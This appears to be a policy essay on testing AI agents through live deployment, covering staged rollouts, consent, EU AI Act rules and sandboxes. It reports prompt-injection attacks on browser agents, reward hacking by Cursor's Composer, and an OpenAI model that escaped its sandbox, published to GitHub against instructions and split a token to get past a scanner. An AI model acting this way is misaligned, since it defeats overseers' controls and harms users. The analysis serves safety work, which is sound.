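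Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to the statement for another reason. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that it subtly tipped the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Under that burden of proof, gaps in a developer's knowledge would count in favour of release. A developer could instead deploy iteratively but require good evidence of safety before each step. An outsider can't tell from the phrase "learning from deployment" which rule a company follows.

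### Speed and cost

Realistic test environments are expensive to build and soon go out of date. Users bring current machines and real tasks, and many report problems without being asked. A developer can therefore learn more in a week of live use than in months of simulation, and for less money. Cherny describes a "fire hose" of comments from colleagues in the early days of Claude Code. He often fixed problems within minutes, which encouraged people to report more. His team built Cowork in about ten days. He says Anthropic has to release products somewhat earlier than feels comfortable to get this kind of feedback.

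This calculation leaves out what users may lose. Cherny told Platformer that he once had Cowork book eight flights and five hotels. It worked for a couple of hours and made only one mistake, choosing a hotel that cost about $5,000 a night. Cherny noticed and told it to rebook. If a customer had missed the mistake, or if the booking had been non-refundable, the customer would have paid for the room while Anthropic learned from the error.

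Live testing also loses some of its cost advantage over time, because a developer can reuse a good isolated test on every new version but has to redo some of the work for each live trial.

### Competition, revenue and training data

Developers would have reasons to release agents early even if they learned nothing about safety. Cherny says that when he was working alone on Claude Code, "our only advantage was speed" in a crowded market for coding tools. He was explaining why he encourages his team to work fast, and he didn't say that Anthropic had skipped a safety check. But competition gives a company the same incentive to hurry decisions about releases. He also told Platformer that Anthropic wanted a coding product because it "helps us build better coding models and it helps us study safety", so by his account safety was only one of the motives.

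Success adds to the pressure. According to a second transcript from Versolexis, the podcast interview's host put Claude Code's revenue at $2 billion. Browser makers face similar competition. In *AI web browsers are here. They're not safe*, Snow (2026) wrote that attackers could trick AI browsers into stealing users' data, and that the companies building them had decided the risk was worth taking.

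A developer's safety findings can be true even when it has a commercial motive, but that motive makes a release harder to delay. One way to judge a live test is therefore to ask what result would have stopped it. OpenAI can point out that it paused access to the long-running model. Anthropic said it wanted attack success rates "much closer to zero" before expanding its Chrome pilot, but it attached no number to that condition, so it alone could decide when the condition had been met.

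Live use also produces training data. Cursor trains its Composer model through reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's actions and adjusts the model to make high-scoring actions more likely. In March 2026 the company described how it does this with customers:

1. Cursor puts a version of Composer into the live product and collects billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) from customers' sessions.
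2. Software converts customers' responses into scores, and Cursor uses them to adjust the model.
3. The company runs the new version through its own tests to check that it hasn't become significantly worse.
4. If the results are good, customers get the new version, and the process starts again.

A full cycle takes about five hours. The training works best on data from the version that Cursor is about to adjust, so the company needs a constant supply of fresh sessions. This kind of training gives the developer a reason to continue indefinitely, whereas a trial meant to answer a question can end once the developer has the answer.

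Jackson and colleagues report modest gains for Composer 1.5 in live comparisons. The agent's edits stayed in customers' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson's team doesn't say how many customers took part or give margins of error, so the two smaller changes are hard to interpret.

The training also caused faults. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which Composer had made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. Later it learned to ask customers clarifying questions when an edit looked risky, because the scoring didn't penalise code it hadn't written. Cursor saw from its monitoring that the model was making fewer and fewer edits, and changed the scoring.

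This is *reward hacking*, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developer wanted. Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder in live use, because people who need to get work done are more likely to reject bad work that would pass a benchmark. That is plausible for failures that people notice. But a customer may keep a faulty edit because nobody read it, and the software would count that edit as a success. The live training itself had also made the model avoid difficult edits while customers were using it.

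### Costs to users and bystanders

A developer learns from a live test, but other people may suffer the harm if it goes wrong. OpenAI emphasises that it can pause a model or roll it back, which can prevent further accidents but can't undo the harm already done.

In one mild example, OpenAI's long-running model published a training method on GitHub during an internal evaluation, despite instructions to post results only in the company's Slack. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants in a public contest had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 also used the method when another company tested that model on the same contest. It is hard to call this harm, since the other participants benefited. But they had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and it is no longer possible to tell from the later records what they would have achieved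 without the method.

A personal computer holds information about many bystanders, including people who have emailed the user or shared folders with the user, and people in family photographs. The user can't consent on their behalf by clicking "I agree".

Users who test an agent may be doing work that companies normally pay for. Participants in the Chrome pilot even had to pay for the chance, since only subscribers to a plan costing $100 or $200 a month could join the waitlist, according to BGR's *Anthropic Just Launched A Claude Agent For The Chrome Browser*. They did volunteer, though, and they got early access to a tool they wanted. That seems fair to people who understand what they are testing and can cope with its mistakes, but less fair to someone who needs the tool for work and has no finished alternative.

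Testing on real users can also produce poor evidence. Users choose their own tasks, overlook some failures, and may stop using the agent after a bad experience without reporting it. A developer that receives few complaints can't easily tell whether the agent made few mistakes or users reported few of them. If the evidence is too poor to answer the developer's questions, the developer has exposed people to risk and learned very little.

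Critics also suspect that the label "research preview" can shift blame to users. Cherny's explanation of the label implies that Anthropic doesn't yet know whether the product is safe, and users should be told that. But after an accident, a developer could cite the same label as proof that the user had accepted the risk. On its help page for Atlas, OpenAI lists several safeguards and then advises users to be cautious and monitor the agent. There is no direct evidence that either company chose its wording to escape responsibility, and a release without warnings would be worse. Still, a warning is fair only if the user can act on it. Researchers at Brave, another browser maker, hid instructions for Comet in an image, in text that people couldn't see, so even a user who watched the screen carefully would have missed them.

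### Willison's doubt about browser agents

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, doubts that more testing can solve this problem. On 25 August 2025 he wrote that he expected the whole idea of a browser extension with an agent to be "fatally flawed". He reasoned that a language model receives the user's instructions and the contents of a web page as one stream of text. Many people had tried to make models reliably tell the two apart, and he thought nobody had convincingly succeeded. If he is right, a pilot can find individual attacks for the developer to block, but the weakness that makes them possible will remain.

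Anthropic announced its Chrome pilot the next day. Anthropic's safeguards had cut the success rate of its test attacks from 23.6% to 11.2% when the agent acted without asking for approval. Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". Repeated attempts raise the risk. If each had an independent 11.2% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would succeed at least once about 70% of the time (1 − 0.888¹⁰). By default, the agent asked before high-risk actions such as purchases, but Willison didn't think it reasonable to expect ordinary users to make good decisions about these dangers. He still called Anthropic's approach the most open-eyed he had seen.

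Willison's *8 posts tagged “browser-agents”* includes his later opinions. In October 2025, he wrote that he wouldn't trust any of these products until security researchers had given them "a very thorough beating". In December, he used Anthropic's agent to find a forgotten setting in one of his web accounts, which took less than two minutes. He called the experience very positive but remained "deeply skeptical" of browser agents, and said he had watched this one "like a hawk". In February 2026, he was impressed when Claude added labels to a chart on a web page, though he wasn't sure from the transcript which browser tool it had used.

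Meanwhile, after several months with its highest-paying subscribers, Anthropic opened the extension to those on cheaper plans and to business customers, as TechRadar's *I tried the new Claude in Chrome extension* reported. It has since made the agent generally available. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* says the company trains the model on attacks from its own automated attackers, outside testers and the monitoring of real use. It also says that additional classifiers, programs that look for signs of an attack, let the agent safely do more on its own. Live use has therefore contributed to the defences, as Anthropic had hoped, but it is harder to say how much, because the other two sources might have produced the same attacks.

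None of this refutes Willison's doubt that these agents could be safe, since his own successes show only that they can be useful. His doubt still looks well founded if "safely" means that no attack ever gets through, because OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be eliminated. But he could turn out to be wrong if it means that harm is rare enough for the benefits to be worth it. To find out, developers would have to count how often attacks harm real users. A low success rate in Anthropic's own tests can't replace that count, because it depends on which attacks the company tried.

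### Small trial or broad release

The variety of real tasks, the habits of real users and the possibility that models behave differently in tests are good reasons for a small trial. A few dozen participants can expose faults that nobody thought to test for. The trial is justified if the developer has already learned what it can from isolated tests, has written down what it still wants to learn, and has made sure that participants could recover from the worst likely mistake. The case for learning from small failures depends heavily on that last condition. An agent with a new ability may fail in new ways, so it should start with less access than its predecessor had.

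These reasons don't justify a broad release. The ten-thousandth user adds little to what a developer knows about common faults, yet faces much the same risk as the tenth. Determined attackers and very rare failures do appear only when many people use an agent. OpenAI also wants to give society time to adapt, which a trial among its own staff can't do. But a developer would learn a lot from a disaster too, so the prospect of learning isn't enough to justify a broad release. The developer should have to show, with evidence from smaller trials, that the benefits outweigh the expected harm to users and bystanders. Brundage's objection matters most here, because a lack of proof that an agent is dangerous is weak evidence of safety when only a few people have used it.

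Speed and cost are good reasons to choose one test over another only when the two are about equally safe for everyone affected. A developer that releases an agent for revenue or training data should not present the release as a safety test. If an agent has tidied fifty employees' desktops without losing anything, the developer has grounds to try it on a few hundred messier ones, but not yet to install it on everyone's.

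## Choosing whom and what to expose, and with whose consent

A developer that decides to test an agent live must choose which users to expose first and what the agent may access. Testing usually begins with recorded requests and ends with the public. Later stages put more people at risk, so each one should test something that the earlier ones couldn't.

### From recordings to the public

The table sets out one procedure for an agent that tidies desktops.

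| Stage | What it adds | Who bears the risk | Show before moving on | Go back if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | How the new version handles requests that people really made | People whose data is in the recordings | The new version makes known serious mistakes no more often than the old one | It attempts a harmful action that the harness would have let through |
| Shadow mode | How it copes with today's files, clutter included | Users, and anyone whose documents the agent reads | Users say they would have approved the logged moves and every deletion | It proposes deleting something irreplaceable, or sends data somewhere unexpected |
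| Staff | What happens after real actions, and how people correct them | Employees, colleagues who share folders, and outsiders the agent can reach | Staff have restored files after real mistakes, and the logs explain each mistake | It gets around a restriction, or nobody can explain what it did |
| Invited volunteers | Unfamiliar computers, and people who don't know how the agent works | Volunteers and their families, clients and contacts | Volunteers notice mistakes and recover without the developer's help | A volunteer loses something for good, or the agent harms a bystander |
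| Staged rollout | Rare combinations, and attackers who ignore small trials | People whom nobody selected | Each larger group fares no worse than the one before | Serious harm occurs, or reports arrive faster than staff can investigate them |

Shadow mode can show whether current users agree with the agent's proposed moves if the developer asks them. The log alone contains only the agent's proposals.

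Employees usually come next because the company can restore their machines. But they are poor stand-ins for the public because they know how the agent works and their documents are more likely to have backups. An agent that never loses an engineer's file may still do badly on a family's shared laptop.

Volunteers should differ from staff, but the most informative volunteers may be the least able to recover from an agent's mistake. A developer would learn a lot from testing an agent on the computer of someone with ten years of unsorted photographs and no backup, but that person could lose the photographs. The developer should help them make a backup before the test or choose someone else.

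Exposure depends on more than the number of participants. Ten people who connect their email and bank accounts may face more danger than a hundred who let the agent rearrange one folder. A developer can expand a test by adding people, folders, accounts or permitted actions, or by letting the agent work unattended for longer. Changing one of these at a time makes a sudden rise in mistakes much easier to explain.

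Some safeguards also need adjusting once people use them. Google designed a filter for Chrome's agent that limits which websites it may read during a task and, separately, where it may click or type. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, writes that the first version tracked only the sites where the agent may do both. He explains that the right balance is hard to find without seeing how users' tasks interact with the filter. This is a legitimate reason to release in stages, but the earliest users get the simpler protection. Google can deliver fixes quickly through automatic updates, but an update can't recover stolen data.

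How far back in testing an agent should go after a failure depends on the fault. If volunteers misread an approval request, the developer can redesign it and try it on people working with invented files. If the agent ignored an instruction, it needs new isolated tests based on the incident, then another round with staff. A new model should start again with replay, even if the product around it already has millions of users, because those people used a different model.

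### Claude in Chrome

Anthropic took its browser agent through the later stages over about a year. Employees used early versions to manage calendars, schedule meetings, draft email replies and handle expense reports. In August 2025, Anthropic announced a pilot for 1,000 subscribers from a waitlist in *Piloting Claude in Chrome*. It wanted people who were comfortable with an agent acting for them and whose set-ups weren't "safety-critical or otherwise sensitive". The announcement doesn't mention any check on applicants' computers, so applicants apparently had to judge for themselves whether their set-ups qualified.

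Before the pilot, Anthropic attacked the agent with 123 test cases based on 29 scenarios, with the agent set to act without asking for approval. In one, an email apparently from the user's employer told staff to delete messages for "mailbox hygiene" and said no further confirmation was necessary. The agent deleted the user's email. New defences stopped that attack and more than halved the attacks' overall success rate, to 11.2%. For a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, including form fields that people can't see, the rate fell from 35.7% to zero.

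Anthropic also blocked the agent from sites offering financial services, adult content and pirated content. The agent couldn't open volunteers' online banks, but it could still reach their email, where the mailbox attack had worked. Even so, an attack success rate of 11.2% was easier to justify for 1,000 volunteers than for the public, because such a small group was an unattractive target.

Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers on 24 November and to its Pro, Team and Enterprise plans on 18 December. It based the first expansion partly on a new test, in which an automated attacker combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic tested both the pilot's original safeguards and improved ones. With Claude Sonnet 4, the improved safeguards reduced the attack success rate from 10.7% to 2.0%. Replacing Sonnet 4 with the newer Opus 4.5 while keeping the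 original safeguards reduced it only to 7.6%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the software around the model, and a developer that had only switched to a better model would have had much weaker grounds for expanding.

Later figures are lower still. Anthropic's help page *Use Claude in Chrome safely* gives a rate below 0.08% for the company's configuration with Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports zero for a more recent model.

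| Version | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot without the new defences | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | 23.6% |
| Pilot with the new defences | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | 11.2% |
| Sonnet 4 with the pilot's original safeguards | 100 attempts per environment | 10.7% |
| Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards | 100 attempts per environment | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.8 with later safeguards | Internal test combining known techniques | Under 0.08% |
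| Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |

The tests differ, so the column doesn't show a single trend, but the improvement is too large to dismiss. Readers could also make too much of the zero. Anthropic reports that on the evaluation it first developed for the pilot, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 or two other recent models, even without the extra software that screens for attacks. Once every new model passes a test, the developer can no longer use it to compare their safety. In a general prompt-injection test by the security firm Gray Swan, which isn't limited to browsers, attackers still succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. A rate of 0.08% is one attack in 1,250, which could still mean many victims if attackers target a popular product.

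All these figures come from staged attacks. Anthropic's post on the November expansion gives no count of attacks on the pilot's 1,000 volunteers, so outsiders can't tell what harm, if any, they suffered.

Anthropic expanded what the agent could do as well as the number of users. During the pilot, it added scheduled tasks and work across several tabs. The agent can now visit financial sites with permission, and in the version most subscribers use, it approves its own lower-risk actions by default after software screens them. Willison had doubted that ordinary users could make good decisions about these risks, and software now makes many of those decisions. This may well be safer than asking people to approve everything, but the product now differs from the one the volunteers tried, so their experience is weak evidence about the current version.

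### The long-running model that went back

The long-running model that OpenAI paused and later restored to limited use failed at the staff stage, where it took unwanted actions that earlier tests had missed. The same model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry.

Those tests had suited models that gave up sooner. This one spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then published its training method on GitHub against instructions. A tester who had stopped the run after twenty minutes would have recorded that the agent stayed in its sandbox. Its directions also conflicted, because the contest's instructions told entrants to submit their results on GitHub.

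In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner detected a login token in its first attempt and blocked it. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them, and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never detected the complete token. In comments to the user, the model wrote that it was doing this to get past the scanner. A safeguard that checks one action at a time can miss such a plan because each step may look acceptable, so OpenAI's new monitor checks the whole sequence.

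This is the clearest published example of an agent going back a stage, but it's unclear how much of the lesson required live use. The GitHub incident happened during an internal evaluation, and in the other case the model was probing an evaluation's servers. Longer isolated tests might have revealed both problems, but OpenAI may not have known it needed them until it saw how the model behaved over many hours.

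OpenAI rated the misbehaviour that its new safeguards missed in replays as low-severity. In one case, for no good reason, the model explored its user's other machines and tried unsuccessfully to log in to other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. OpenAI may have been right that neither did much damage. But a company deciding whether to resume should also consider the damage such actions could have done, since it can't rely on a command timing out.

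OpenAI notes that the model doesn't always repeat its earlier misbehaviour in replays, partly because its runs vary and partly because the reconstruction is imperfect. A replay without misbehaviour may therefore mean only that the model didn't try again. That is a good reason to restore access to a few people under monitoring before widening it, as OpenAI did.

When the monitor pauses a session, the user can examine it and let the work continue. This is convenient after a false alarm, but the user may be accepting a risk on behalf of colleagues whose machines the agent can reach. Those colleagues also need a way to report a problem and stop the session.

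### What a volunteer should know

Clicking "I agree" on a product's terms of service is weak evidence that someone chose to take part in a test. Few people read the terms, which cover the whole product and may not explain what the developer is trying to learn or which version it is testing. People who already depend on the product may have no practical way to refuse.

The EU's AI Act has a stricter standard for the tests it covers. It defines informed consent as a freely given, specific, unambiguous and voluntary willingness to take part in a particular test, according to Springlex's copy of *Article 61*. Under *Article 61*, the developer must first explain the test's nature, objectives and conditions, any inconvenience it may cause and how long the person will take part. People can refuse or leave at any time without giving a reason or suffering for it, according to The Art of Service's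 summary, *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.61*.

That standard is worth following even where the law doesn't require it. A notice for the desktop agent could be short:

> For two weeks, our agent will sort the files in your Documents folder. We want to find out how often it puts them in the wrong place. It will make mistakes and may delete something you need, so please finish the backup before you start. The agent sends the contents of your files to our servers, and our engineers can read them if they investigate a fault. Please leave out folders that you share or that belong to your employer. You can stop at any time. If you do, we will help you put everything back and will delete the data we collected. If you lose anything because of the agent, call us, and we will pay to recover it.

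The last promise is unusual. On its help page, Anthropic tells users of the Chrome agent that they remain responsible for everything it does for them, including purchases and messages. That is understandable for a finished product that people direct themselves, but harder to justify in a trial, where volunteers are helping the developer learn. The developer should normally pay for losses that a careful volunteer couldn't have prevented.

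Employees need a real choice as well. Someone whose manager announces that the whole team is trying a new agent may not feel free to decline. The company can let people opt out privately and give them another way to do the same work. The developer should ask both volunteers and employees for consent again if it gives the agent new permissions or a much more capable model, because their original consent didn't cover those changes.

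### People who never agreed

A volunteer's consent doesn't cover her sister, her clients or her employer. Anthropic warns on its help page that the agent's screenshots may capture other people's private information, and strongly advises users not to let the agent interact with sites that contain it. Taken literally, this advice would rule out email and shared calendars, which are among the uses Anthropic's own staff tried. Most users will ignore advice that excludes so much of what the product is for, and the people it is meant to protect will never know that it was ignored.

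A developer can't get consent from everyone who has ever emailed a volunteer. It can limit the harm to them by collecting as little of their correspondence as possible, keeping it out of training data and deleting it soon after the test. It should be stricter about getting consent from people whom the agent contacts or whose files it changes, because the agent may make them lose money, time or work, and the developer can often find out who they are.

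Developers could let the agent send email only to a list of people who have agreed to receive its messages, and have it write drafts for everyone else. Each message should state that an AI agent wrote it as part of a test and give the address of a person who can correct mistakes. The volunteer should get the owner's permission to include a shared folder, or leave it out. The volunteer also needs an employer's permission to include files that belong to the employer, even if they are on the volunteer's own laptop.

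Developers sometimes cannot identify beforehand the people a test will affect. OpenAI could not have obtained advance consent from the contestants who built on its leaked training method, so their protection depended entirely on the agent's limits and on how quickly OpenAI responded.

The AI Act's consent rule may not help bystanders much either, because the Act defines a test subject as a person who participates in the test. Someone who receives an unexpected email from an agent has arguably not participated in the test.

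### The EU's rules on real-world tests

The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, but under Article 2(8) this exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions (see the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, 2026). A developer therefore can't avoid the Act by calling a trial on people's computers research. However, the special rules for such trials, in Articles 60 and 61, apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk.

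For those systems, the developer must meet several conditions:

- **Plan and approval.** The developer submits a test plan to the market surveillance authority of the country where the test takes place, and registers the test. If the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, its silence counts as approval unless national law demands an explicit decision, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60*.
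- **Time limit.** Article 60 allows six months, with a possible extension of another six.
- **Consent.** Participants must give informed consent beforehand. There is an exception for law enforcement where asking would make the test impossible.
- **Oversight.** Competent people must supervise the test, and members of vulnerable groups must receive extra protection.
- **Reversibility.** It must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions.

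The European Commission's *Recital 141*, the part of the Act that explains the purpose of these rules, adds that the developer should delete participants' personal data when they withdraw. The reversibility condition suits a system that scores exam papers better than one that acts, because a teacher can ignore a score but nobody can take back a sent email. On a strict reading, a high-risk agent being tested could take only actions that somebody could later undo.

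A general desktop agent probably isn't high-risk under the EU's AI Act. WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) lists high-risk areas including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and employment, and the classification depends mainly on what the developer intends the system to do. An agent sold to rank job applicants falls within these areas, unlike one for tidying files and booking travel. A general agent that a manager uses to rank applicants is harder to classify, and a developer that expects such use should either forbid it during the trial or take legal advice.

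A research preview for paying subscribers may fall outside Article 60 for another reason. The article covers tests before a system goes on the market, and a product that customers can already buy is probably on the market, even if it is called a preview. In that case, if the agent were high-risk, the developer would face the Act's ordinary duties instead of the testing rules.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July law amending the Act, extended the testing rules to more products, but not to general desktop agents. Article 60 now also covers AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. A new Article 60a lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in other products, including vehicles and aircraft, under national frameworks that require an agreed test plan.

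Another change, more important for agents, now allows the EU's AI Office to set up its own *AI regulatory sandbox*, a supervised testing programme and not a sandbox in the technical sense. It would be open to systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, which include many agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Smaller companies would have priority. Member states must have at least one such programme of their own running by 2 August 2027.

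In these programmes, the developer and the authority agree on a plan, which can include tests on real users. According to Osborne Clarke's July 2026 version of the amended Act, national authorities can suspend a test if it poses a significant risk that can't be reduced. A developer that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids fines under the Act, but remains liable for damage to third parties. Taking part is voluntary for the developer of a desktop agent, and it would give a cautious developer an outsider with the power to stop the trial.

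KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024) reported that most of the original Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus has changed parts of the timetable, so anyone planning a high-risk test should check the current dates.

### Data-protection duties

European data-protection law applies to a trial whether or not the agent is high-risk. Under the recital, consent to take part in a test is separate from consent to the processing of personal data, so a single checkbox shouldn't cover both. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally doesn't apply to a person who sorts family photographs at home, but it does apply to a developer that receives those photographs on its servers.

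The developer's main duties under the GDPR are to:

- have a legal basis for each use of the data, treating the running of the agent, the study of its mistakes and the training of new models as separate purposes;
- collect and keep no more than those purposes require;
- tell people how it uses their data, including people whose details came from somebody else's inbox, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort;
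- meet stricter conditions for sensitive information such as health records, which an ordinary Documents folder may well contain;
- assess the risks in writing beforehand if the trial is likely to put people's rights at high risk;
- report a data breach to the regulator within 72 hours unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk;
- have proper safeguards before sending data outside the EU.

These duties apply even during replay and shadow mode, before the agent changes anything. Screenshots need particular care because they capture whatever is in view. Anthropic says it can keep a copy of the latest screenshot when its Chrome agent screens its own actions. A volunteer who asks for deletion will expect that copy to be deleted too, and the developer can promise this only if it knows where every copy is. The developer should also keep the data out of model training for at least as long as volunteers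 can withdraw, because removing one person's files from a trained model is much harder than deleting them from a server.

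## Limiting what the agent can do to a personal computer

Even when a volunteer has consented to a test, the agent may still delete a signed contract. Testers can try to block harmful actions individually, or they can restrict the agent's access so that even its worst action does tolerable damage. Engineers use the term *blast radius* for the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from May 2026, better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage from a failure grows as agents get more capable and receive more access. Anthropic therefore recommends restricting access first, then adding protections that are less certain to work.

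### Asking the user each time

The simplest protection is to make the agent ask for approval before it acts. When Anthropic launched Claude Code, the agent could read files freely but needed permission to change a file, run a command or use the network. This seemed reasonable because most users were programmers who could tell what a command would do. Users approved about 93% of the requests, and within weeks Anthropic saw *approval fatigue*, in which people pay less attention as requests pile up.

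That figure alone doesn't prove inattention, since most of what an agent asks to do is harmless. Anthropic later tested attention directly, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the results. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a programming study, and the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than people at their own computers. But even if real users refused three times as often, they would still approve more than half of such commands.

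People seem to pay more attention when there is less to approve. In the same article, Anthropic reports that users reject only 3% of requests for single actions but 39% of the plans the agent presents. They may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety. Still, a tester could show a volunteer one list of proposed moves and deletions instead of forty separate requests.

A permission request can also be too hard for the user to understand. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) gave several agents tasks that each needed a single file operation, and Codex's longest command was 330 characters. A short command can be just as hard to understand if it runs a script that the user hasn't read.

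Many people turn the requests off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that automatic approval rises from roughly 20% among new users to over 40% by 750 sessions, while interruptions rise from about 5% to 9% of turns. Resilient Cyber considers this change a deliberate strategy, but The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Interrupting can stop a slow mistake on the screen, but a user can't react to a deletion before the file is gone.

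### Letting software review each action

Anthropic's answer to approval fatigue is *auto mode*, in which a second model approves or blocks the agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

1. Software scans what the agent reads for hidden instructions and adds a warning if it finds any.
2. Some actions go ahead without review, including reading, searching and editing files inside the project folder.
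3. The second model checks everything else, such as typed commands and changes outside the folder. It makes a quick decision first and reasons at length only if that decision is to block.
4. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to decide.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could sway its decision.

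In a sample of 10,000 real actions, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It caught about 83% of overeager actions, in which the agent goes further than the user wanted. The 83% figure is based on 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 70% and 91%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a programmer's request to "clean up" a proposed change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the shared history, and a request to "tidy my desktop" is at least as vague.

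An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), also found the reviewer weakest on vague requests. Its 128 prompts made the user's aim clear but left the target, extent or risk open. The reviewer let through 81% of the unsafe actions, and 92.9% in tasks that involved clearing up leftover files. More than a third of all changes were edits inside the project folder, which the reviewer never checks. Ji and colleagues note that their prompts were deliberately difficult, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's. Anthropic has also strengthened the reviewer since the test, which took place in April 2026.

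Not reviewing edits inside the folder matters more on a desktop than in a programming project. Anthropic exempts these edits from review because programmers can inspect and reverse them with version control, software that records each change to their code. Few people have version control for their desktop files, where the agent could use its own editing tool to overwrite a contract without the reviewer checking the change.

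Even so, the reviewer did much better than people when both faced the same dangerous commands in the study of 1,053 testers, blocking 89% of them. In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested was also less common in auto mode (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%). However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan by November 2026, so a tester who wants to study how people handle approval requests has to switch it off.

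Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the reviewer is better than constant requests for permission, but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. A company hired by Anthropic made 720 attempts to hijack recent Claude models with hidden instructions while auto mode was on, and none succeeded. Willison wants more independent confirmation and would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

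### Restricting files and network access

An operating-system sandbox blocks certain actions regardless of what the agent intends or what the user has clicked. If a user's real folder is inside the sandbox, the agent can still damage everything in it.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why the sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. An agent with free network access could send out any password it read. An agent that could change any file could weaken the sandbox and regain network access. In Claude Code, the sandbox lets commands read files but change them only in the working folder, and it blocks the network by default. The same limits apply to every script or program a command starts, so nobody has to predict what a script will do.

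This cut permission requests by 84%. The few that remain have a better chance of getting the user's attention.

The sandbox also stops legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues found reports of sandboxes blocking programmers' tests and builds. Many harnesses then offer to run the command again without the sandbox, and repeated offers encourage people to turn the sandbox off permanently.

A *virtual machine* is a simulated computer that runs inside a real one and has its own operating system. Anthropic used one for Cowork because it didn't expect office workers to judge typed commands. The virtual machine can reach a folder that the user chooses and a settings folder, but no other files on the user's computer. The user's passwords and keys stay outside it.

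This isolation caused practical problems. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent loop outside and kept only code execution inside, which let the agent help users fix such errors. Companies also complained that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators collect logs afterwards, but a tester also needs live monitoring to stop a bad run in progress.

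The table compares Cowork with Claude Code and with the temporary containers in which Anthropic's chat service runs code.

| | Server container (claude.ai) | Developer's terminal (Claude Code) | Desktop virtual machine (Cowork) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Temporary files on Anthropic's servers, none on the user's computer | The user's files, command line and network, unless a sandbox restricts them | A folder that the user chooses, and any services the user connects |
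| Reliance on the user | None for containing the code | The user must understand commands and notice mistakes | The user must choose the folder and services sensibly |
| Worst-case damage | Loss of the session's files, or harm to Anthropic's systems if the container fails | Loss of the working folder with the sandbox on, or of anything the user can change with it off | Loss of the chosen folder, and harm through connected services |
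| Main cost | The agent can't work on the user's own files | Interruptions, or dangers that a tired user misses | Slower start and less visibility for security software |

In its own comparison, Anthropic lists the virtual machine as not relying on the user. That is fair, because the user doesn't have to judge commands, but a user who attaches an entire home folder gives up most of the protection.

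### Read-only folders and borrowed keys

A tester can restrict the agent further inside the chosen folder. Cowork offers three modes: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deleting. An agent can destroy a document without deleting it, by replacing its contents. Among the harms that Zhong and colleagues classified, 44% involved writing and 39% deletion. Before relying on a no-delete mode, a tester should check whether the agent can overwrite a file, or replace it by moving another file of the same name on top of it. The tester should also check shortcuts, because a shortcut on the desktop may lead to a folder that the agent isn't supposed to reach.

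An agent that works with online accounts should have its own credentials, limited to the task. In the web version of Claude Code, the agent never holds the user's real key to a code-hosting service. It uses a limited substitute, and software outside the sandbox checks that each change goes to the permitted place before adding the real key. Cowork's virtual machine gets a temporary credential that Anthropic can cancel without affecting the user's own. Parker explains that the agent in Chrome has no direct access to stored passwords and needs the user's confirmation before the browser uses one to sign in to a site.

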